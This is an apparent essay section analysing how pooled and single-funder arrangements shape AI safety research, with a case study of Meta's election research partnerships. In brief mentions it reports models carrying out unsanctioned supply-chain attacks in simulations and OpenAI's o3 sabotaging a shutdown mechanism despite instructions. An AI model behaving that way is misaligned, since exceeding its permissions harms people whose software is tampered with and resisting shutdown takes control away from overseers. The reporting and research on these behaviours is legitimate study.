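Smaller groups of governments have published more pointed results. UK AISI and its American counterpart evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. UK AISI went further on its own that September, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI was by then a major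 donor to the Alignment Project.

So one or two governments were willing to publish findings about a particular company's product, while the full network focused on methods. The drift claim predicts this pattern, but there are other explanations. The network exists partly to spread testing skills, and companies may be willing to give early access to two institutes but not to ten.

Adan and colleagues found that in each exercise the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, so the tests do not look like the work of a committee in which everyone has a veto. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought local risks into the evaluation, but the lead institute ran and scored them. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented role in running models either. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya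 and Canada wanted a larger part. Under this arrangement, partners can widen a test by adding to it, but work on a subject that does not interest the lead institute may never start.

### How "safety" disappeared from the names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute still promised on its grants page to keep both safety and security at the core of innovation.

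The following month, the American institute reportedly told members of its research consortium to drop terms such as AI safety and fairness. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the official explanation of its new role. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in 2024, when the institute still had "Safety" in its name.

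After CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. MLex's trade-press report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the missing word. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology, but neither Britain nor the United States explained why the network dropped "safety" from its name.

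The United States probably found it easier to support a name without the word "safety". The timing fits, but no official document confirms this, and Britain had already dropped the word for its own reasons. The new name also described the network's joint tests fairly accurately.

UK AISI continued its alignment research after the change in vocabulary. It launched the Alignment Project five months after its renaming, and in October 2026 it published an investigation into why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Fairness research was more vulnerable, because the American institute had reportedly told its research partners to stop using the word "fairness". A researcher who studies discrimination by AI systems might reasonably apply elsewhere or rewrite the proposal in terms of security.

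If every member of a pool could block a topic, the most restrictive government would decide what the pool could fund. The list of acceptable subjects could shrink after an election even if researchers' views of the science had not changed.

### Agreement on measurement

After the San Diego meeting, the network published eight areas of consensus, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). They include recommendations that few researchers would object to: evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

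The network also listed five open questions, including whether evaluations should use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing a test measures could lead to real-world harm. All ten members had agreed in November 2024 to establish a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI, but fifteen months later they had not settled this question. This is the clearest sign of narrowing in the network's record, although the doubt is reasonable because many public benchmarks do not measure risk.

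The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide helps outside evaluators choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and fix common errors. Three members also published their own answers to the open questions. Canada wrote about what evaluators should disclose, France about what to prioritize when resources are limited, and Singapore about testing whole systems rather than models, but none of the three papers was about risk models. Publishing separately let each institute argue for a position without first persuading the other nine members.

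Defenders of this work can reply that governments need shared measurements before they can do anything else together. Suppose two governments agree to restrict any model that completes more than half the tasks in a cyberattack test. If one allows ten attempts at each task and the other allows only one, the same model might score 60% in one country and 40% in the other, and the agreement would fail the first time they used it. Differences in test settings are a real risk, because UK AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

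The reply is persuasive for agreements that depend on test scores, but much joint action doesn't depend on them. Governments could share reports of AI incidents, or pay for research on how companies handle them, without agreeing on how to score a benchmark. The network's next planned step is also more guidance on measurement, especially for agents. An agreed limit on a dangerous capability would be better evidence that measurement leads to action.

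### The Singapore Consensus

A conference in Singapore in April 2025 produced a much broader agreement, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from bodies such as UK AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft over several rounds to reflect broad consensus. Contributors included employees of American developers and researchers at Chinese universities and laboratories.

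The document highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors, such as risk thresholds, records of serious incidents and ways to assess a company's risk management. The model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on safety.

Some of the most important AI evaluations are poorly suited to cooperation between governments that distrust each other. A country might gain by warning others that a new model could help criminals, but it might not want to share better methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that work on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities could leak national security information to a rival.

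The organisers went beyond areas of mutual interest and included agent foundations, safety by design, and corrigibility (research on making powerful systems accept correction or shutdown). They left out AI policy research because they wanted a technical agenda.

A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) left out some of the contested material. It has no equivalent of the earlier passage on corrigibility and agent foundations, and it describes current methods for safety by design as impractical for frontier systems. Attendance may be part of the reason. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where agent foundations began, contributed in 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. The organisers also had more real incidents to respond to, and they devoted a separate section to society's resilience to AI failures and misuse.

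The same update moved closer to critical research. One of its priorities is to understand how processes inside organisations lead to missing or inadequate safeguards. Another is infrastructure that would let outside authorities monitor powerful models that companies use only internally. Its contributors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who sat on the steering committee.

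These companies would not necessarily pay for such research. A research agenda can add a topic without dropping another, but a fund with a limited budget has to choose between projects. The 2026 contributors acknowledged that they did not all agree on how to prioritise the research. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's support did not commit any of OpenAI's money.

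### Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants

The Systemic AI Safety Grants are a better guide to what public bodies will fund together. UK AISI ran the programme with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. UK AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) justified the programme on the grounds that the danger from AI depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. Researchers from any field could apply if they were based in Britain.

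UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* (2025) describes how the institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications for seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Over 150 external reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed this shortlist, and UK AISI made the final selection.

Only three of the 20 titles mention evaluating or assessing AI models or agents. Other projects study disinformation during security incidents, AI in judicial decisions, and the skills workers need to deal with AI risks. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang received a grant for work on how AI should make hard choices. Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham develops ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. It comes close to critical research, though its title does not name a company.

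The programme is a good counterexample to the idea that joint funding always leads to evaluations. It is weaker evidence that opponents can fund research together, because UK AISI and UKRI belong to the same state and had little reason to block each other's choices, and no developer was a partner.

The programme continued after the renaming, and UK AISI announced the awards two months later. But UK AISI had planned to follow the seed grants with a call for larger bids, and the next scheme it opened was the Challenge Fund, which focuses on security. It has continued some of its own research on society, including a pilot study of AI and workers' productivity in February 2026. If grants for such work become scarcer, the most likely cause is a change in one government's priorities, which could have happened without any partners.

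## What single funders, companies and donor-only pools support

Drift in pooled funds has to be measured against the choices of organisations that can fund research without persuading partners. Coefficient Giving is the natural starting point because it spends the most, but its choices have changed so much that the comparison needs to cover more than one year.

### Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences

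Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded agent foundations research well before it funded many evaluations. In 2016 it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about the institute's research. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because one leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of the institute's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A pooled fund in which any member could block a grant might not have made the second one.

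By 2024 evaluations dominated Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, mostly because of a call for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. In February 2025 it opened a much broader call, covering 21 topics with about $40 million to spend. Roughly nine of the topics are tests of some kind, such as experiments on whether a model pretends to share its developer's aims during training. Most of the others concern interpretability or protective methods. A few are more speculative, including theory about the kinds of system that training tends to produce and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

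The AI Safety Fund looks narrow compared with the 2025 call but not with the 2024 grants, so the comparison could support either critics or defenders of pooling, depending on the year chosen.

A single donor can also stop funding controversial work. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, withdrew from several small areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including work on the moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz said that such grants had drawbacks beyond the money spent. Private funders can also have commercial ties. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though Coefficient Giving still co-funded the stress test of alignment midtraining, a method that Anthropic uses.

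Schmidt Sciences backs both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, so its own grants show what a member of both pools prefers when it acts alone. In February 2025 it awarded $10 million to 27 projects on the science of AI safety, emphasizing sound methods for testing language models. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who both later became advisers to the Alignment Project, and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, who studies whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. Nine months later the AI Safety Fund gave the University of Illinois a grant on a similar subject.

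Schmidt Sciences asked mainly for better tests when it funded research alone. It has also joined one pool that pays mostly for tests and another, the Alignment Project, that pays for a lot of theory. The second choice would be surprising if pooling pulled its money toward testing.

### What companies study by themselves

Developers also fund research by paying their own scientists, and the resulting papers show what they choose to study when they decide alone. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from the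 companies and 795 from the universities.

The classification had three steps:

1. A keyword search of titles and abstracts, for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", cut the collection roughly in half.
2. An OpenAI language model judged whether each remaining paper really concerned safety or reliability, and rejected about two-thirds.
3. A language model then read each title and abstract and put the paper in exactly one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, or privacy and security.

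For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities produced 3,578. Safety and reliability accounted for about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

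The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and their output in both grew quickly. They published much less on policy, agent safety, or what happens after a product's release. The universities focused far more on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

So developers are willing to study alignment. This fits the record of the Alignment Project, whose company members tolerated a very theoretical agenda, and it counts against the idea that developers in a pool would avoid alignment. But the category is broad and includes making a system functional and helpful, which any company selling a chatbot would want. A large number of papers in it is therefore little evidence of work on agent foundations.

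### The 4% on harm from products in use

Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for research on high-stakes uses and effects of deployed AI. It matched only 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). These are shares of each group's generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety. The table gives the counts by topic, with each count's share of the group's total output in brackets.

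| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
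| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives. Detailed records of how people use a product can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and no company wants to publicize such problems. The researchers found no paper from either group on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

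If this explanation is right, critics of pooled funds may be worried about the wrong gap in funding. A pool that includes developers could pay for alignment theory and still avoid research on whether its members' products mislead patients or keep lonely people talking. None of the titles in the AI Safety Fund's second round is about harm of that kind, nor are any of the 12 Alignment Project grants with public descriptions. Both funds do support work on malicious users or misbehaving models, where the company's business model is not at fault.

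The table supports this only in part. Nearly all of the difference between companies and universities comes from medicine and misinformation, and the medicine part may reflect that universities have medical schools. Without those two topics, the shares are about 3.5% of company papers and 3.2% of university papers. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to hallucinations and coding errors, which harm users but also make products worse. Both groups neglected persuasion and addiction about equally. Commercial incentives cannot easily explain the universities' neglect, but poor access to companies' data might.

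Strauss and colleagues' second explanation is that a philosophy concerned with rare catastrophes shaped the priorities of the companies and then of some university centres. The biggest philanthropic funders of AI safety share that concern. If a foundation worried about extinction and a developer worried about lawsuits both prefer to study models before release, a fund they pool will do the same without any drift.

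The measurements have other limitations. A keyword search for "financial" picks up papers that apply a language model to finance without studying its safety, and only about two-fifths of the matches counted as safety research. The search also misses papers that use different words. The team gave each paper only one category, so several well-known papers on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, were counted under alignment. The team did not collect papers from Meta's website, and a version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, with about 13,000 citations, dropped out of the data. The team does not report checking the language model's labels against human ones.

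Published papers also don't fully reflect what a company studies. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because it had begun withholding results for competitive reasons. A company may know a lot about how its chatbot affects users and publish none of it. The count stops in March 2025, so it cannot show whether the later lawsuits and political attention changed anyone's priorities.

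The study's own funding is a small piece of evidence about drift. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded it, and McGovern is also one of the AI Safety Fund's philanthropic partners. A member of that pool therefore separately funded research critical of developers for neglecting the harm their products do, as one would expect if the pool funded a narrower range of research than its members fund separately. But McGovern may have joined the pool only to fund tests of dangerous capabilities.

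### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no developers among its members, and it combines judgements by a rule designed to protect minority opinions. In 2025 all its money came from Jaan Tallinn, so it was barely a pool in the financial sense. But several people, whom the fund calls recommenders, assess the applications separately before any grants are chosen.

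Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars to a project would be and how quickly that value would fall as the project received more. A computer simulation then gives each recommender part of the budget and has them take turns allocating small amounts. Each amount goes to the project that recommender then values most, given what the project has already received from the others. The donor sees the result and makes the final decision.

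Suppose two recommenders control $100,000 each, and both value a benchmark at 6 points per $1,000. The first values a theory group at 10 points per $1,000 for the first $60,000 and 5 points after that, while the second considers the group's work worthless. If the fund averaged their scores, the theory group would never score above 5 points and the benchmark would receive all $200,000. Under the fund's method, the first recommender gives the theory group $60,000, which the second cannot block, and the benchmark receives the remaining $140,000.

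In 2025 the fund added two tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with their own recommenders. Applicants whose work appealed mainly to people with those values no longer had to persuade the main group of recommenders.

This method has helped pay for research that the AI Safety Fund's rules would exclude. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute while the institute still worked mainly on agent foundations. It has also backed Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for alarming behaviour in companies' released models. One of Palisade's tests was also critical research about a named company's product. In 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, although the researchers had told the model to allow the shutdown.

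Tallinn backs both the AI Safety Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so comparing them holds the donor constant and provides better evidence for drift than most. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the funds also differ in their decision rules, declared scope and applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund might have become just as cautious if it had required its recommenders to agree.

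Developers can still have some influence over a pool they are not part of. Tallinn, for example, is a donor who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A recommender assessing a study that could damage Anthropic would know that he might lose money if the study succeeded.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations announced a much larger coalition called Humanity AI, with $500 million to spend over five years. The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network lead it, and the other members include the Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations but no AI developers. Members can make their own grants in line with the coalition's aims as well as contribute to a common fund, so one member's reluctance need not stop another from funding a project.

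The coalition's five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Strauss and colleagues rarely found similar subjects in the companies' papers. The foundations present the coalition as a way for the public, rather than a few companies, to shape AI. A study of a developer's conduct would fit this programme much better than the AI Safety Fund's.

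Humanity AI's scope, like the AI Safety Fund's, leaves out most contested alignment research, even though no companies were involved in setting it. Agent foundations and safety by construction would not fit it particularly well. The Packard Foundation belongs to both coalitions. It helps pay for tests of biological and cyber risk through the AI Safety Fund and for work on AI's effects on society through Humanity AI, which suggests that the choice of partners affects which subjects a foundation funds. However, stated priorities are weaker evidence than grants, and a commitment to democracy leaves plenty of room for projects that nobody could object to.

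### Whether access requires a pool

In 2026, two developers used direct agreements to give outside assessors far deeper access than either the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project offers in its published terms. This bears on defenders' argument that pooling gives researchers access they could not get alone.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which has twice received money from the AI Safety Fund. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require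 them to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

That last power mattered three weeks later, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was likely responsible for most of the acceleration. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say so, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

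Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which many corporate reports don't tell them, but they still cannot check the result. The British politician Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the information could help other developers move faster, but acknowledged that this made METR's work hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, noting that a company can show Parliament something it does not publish.

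The finding was uncomfortable but not clearly against Anthropic's interests. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with it, and Anthropic's chief executive already wanted a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A harder test would have been to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news site, says METR had planned such a check but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. If so, Anthropic could end the work before there was a finding to censor.

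OpenAI followed with four agreements in November. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the assessors, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
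| Goodfire | Interpretability tools for monitoring and correcting training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |

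OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information and delay publication. Under their agreement, an unfavourable finding is not by itself a reason for a redaction, but redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

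Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on their requests for further access, and Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, a restriction that resembles the AI Safety Fund's early rule about deployed models. It can at least study internal-only models, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

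Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

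Even this reduced access goes well beyond what a typical grant provides. Apollo's project for the AI Safety Fund concerns monitors that judge an agent from the outside. Inside OpenAI, Apollo will see unreleased models, versions saved during training, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Companies apparently find it easier to open their systems to a few people they have approved than to the winners of an open competition, which puts lesser-known researchers at a disadvantage. A pool could help by negotiating standard access terms for all its grantees, though neither of the two AI funds seems to have done so for companies' internal systems.

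Several developers can also give access together without a common fund. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. On redactions, this looks better than the later report on Anthropic alone, but that report dealt with trade secrets about how fast the company was improving its models, a subject four rivals might not have agreed to include.

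In at least two of these arrangements, the money and the access came from different sources. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took none from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. A foundation can therefore pay the researchers while a developer provides access, which leaves the developer with no grant to withhold. The developer can still refuse access the next time, and METR noted, according to Bot Mutiny, that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

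Membership of a pool does not prevent such a refusal either. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic had then belonged to the Alignment Project for more than a year. If the institute was UK AISI, as seems likely, Anthropic turned down the body that runs the fund.

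## Joint research programmes with Facebook and Amazon

The AI safety pools are too new to show what happens when findings hurt a member, but research on social media has a longer record. In 2018 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, began helping academics study its effect on elections, mainly by providing data. A year later Amazon and the US government began sharing the cost of research on fairness in AI.

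### A pool with no company veto

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed Social Science One in the days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) write that academics who work inside a company as consultants can see its data but need its permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but have no data.

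Their solution was to split the roles between two groups of academics. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn whatever they needed to know from inside Facebook, and give up the right to publish it. The commission would then choose other academics, who would receive a limited dataset and could publish without the company's approval.

Eight foundations paid for the research, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which have very different politics. They pooled their money so that no single foundation paid for any one study, and none had a formal role in approving grants. Facebook had no say over reviewers or awards either, though it did agree to the general topic. The commission could reject proposals that touched on trade secrets or confidential lawsuits. If Facebook broke its side of the agreement, the commission had a duty to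 tell the public without asking the company first.

On paper, this protected critical research better than either AI fund's published rules do. The Alignment Project, for instance, told applicants that publishing conditions would depend on who paid.

### The missing data

Peer reviewers chose the first grantees without input from Facebook, and the grantees were announced in May 2019, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019). By August the programme had approved 83 scholars, but they could access only part of the data they had been told to expect. The main missing data were figures on the web links that people had shared on Facebook.

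The foundations then said they would recommend winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the data by 30 September. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) made this ultimatum public. In their letter, the foundations said the shortage of data had made some of the approved research difficult or impossible, but they blamed technical and legal complexities that nobody had fully understood at the start. The Social Science Research Council, which administered the grants, paused its reviews and promised to pay existing grantees in full whatever happened.

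Facebook released another dataset in September, but not the full one. The foundations decided not to support the project further, and the Hewlett Foundation (2019) said the original project would finish at the end of the year. John Arnold, one of the funders, wrote that "little could be learned because of the data made available", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says*.

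In December the co-chairs and European advisers of Social Science One published a statement calling the situation "untenable". They credited Facebook as the first company to try such a partnership, but asked for independent auditors because every finding depended on trusting the company to have supplied complete and accurate data.

Facebook released the full dataset in 2020, after the foundations had left. It contained more than 10 trillion numbers describing 38 million links, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. The advisers had been right to worry about accuracy. In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* reported that Facebook's data covered only about half of its American users. The company had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, and researchers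 had already used the data in many studies.

The error does not seem to have been self-serving. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier analysis with corrected figures in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, and their main result held. The correction lowered fake news from 10% to 7% of the clicks in the dataset, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

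This pool did not avoid critical research when it chose its grants, but approved projects then needed data that only Facebook could supply. Privacy law gave Facebook a real reason for caution, and nobody has shown that it withheld data to escape criticism. Still, for scholars whose projects depended on the missing data, the effect was much the same as a veto. The foundations' main sanction was to stop paying, which ended the pool.

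### Who controlled the 2020 election studies

Meta's next partnership had no pooled foundation funding. The company turned to Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University on King and Persily's recommendation, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 more academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election.

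The division of control is clearest in two sources. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) contains the team's own account. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project from outside the team.

| Matter | Arrangement |
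|---|---|
| Costs | Meta paid for the studies; the academics took no money for taking part |
| Analysis plan and text of the papers | The lead academics had the final say |
| Unwelcome results | Meta could not block publication |
| Changes to the platforms | The academics designed the experiments, but Meta had to agree |
| Raw data on individuals | Meta kept it; the academics could check the code |
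| Privacy and legal questions | Meta could refuse a request |

Nine of the deactivation paper's academic authors had at some point received money from Meta, advised it or owned its shares. However, Wagner said that some of the outside academics were longtime critics of Meta or of social media in general.

### What the experiments found

The team changed what consenting users saw, or paid them to leave, and compared them with a control group. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results.

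| Change | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Facebook's algorithm | Much less time on the platform; over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content | No significant change in polarization |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, and less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarization |
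| About a third less from politically like-minded sources | Less uncivil content and misinformation | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Account deactivated for six weeks | Less political activity, mainly online; less knowledge of the news | Polarization changed little, if at all |

Another paper in the series, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout.

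In one early paper that was less comfortable for Meta, the team used data on 208 million American users and found that Facebook's algorithm and people's own sharing both increased the separation between liberal and conservative audiences for political news. Most sources of misinformation had conservative audiences. The paper came out on the same day as the first experiments, so the academics' right to publish held even when the findings were awkward.

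The experiments cannot show whether years of social media use make people more polarized. They lasted three months at most and ran during an election season, when Wagner thought a reduction in polarization was least likely to appear.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner attended 350 online meetings and interviewed people on both sides. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

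His reasons mostly concern decisions made before there were any results. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization, and Meta refused. The team could therefore test what happened when Facebook removed or reordered something, but not whether a better design was possible. A company might have good engineering reasons to refuse, but it would also have to explain itself if a new feature succeeded and never reached its users.

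Meta's researchers also told Wagner that they expected the experiments to have the smallest effects, and recommended finishing those papers first. The advice was reasonable, because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. Following it also meant that much of the first news coverage suggested Facebook was not to blame for polarization.

Access to information depended on asking the right question. One group of academics asked Meta for data on which users were connected to one another, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more.

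Meta could not edit the papers, but it could publicly interpret them. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, as writing that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought this went beyond the papers, and that few serious people had ever blamed social media alone. The journal *Science* also objected. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers appeared, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

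### Changes to Facebook's algorithm

A more serious dispute concerned the control group in the experiment on chronological feeds. This group was supposed to see the normal Facebook feed, but during the experiment Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to it, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The paper did not report these changes.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the consequences using the dataset on shared links that Meta had eventually released through Social Science One. Beginning on election day, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The original experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argued that the temporary changes might explain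 a considerable part of that gap.

If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was about 59. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been roughly 78, still below the chronological feed's, but by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election.

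Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate has weaknesses. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and covered periods that only partly overlapped. The original paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, but readers could not judge how much this mattered without knowing that the system had changed during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the episode to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their pollution.

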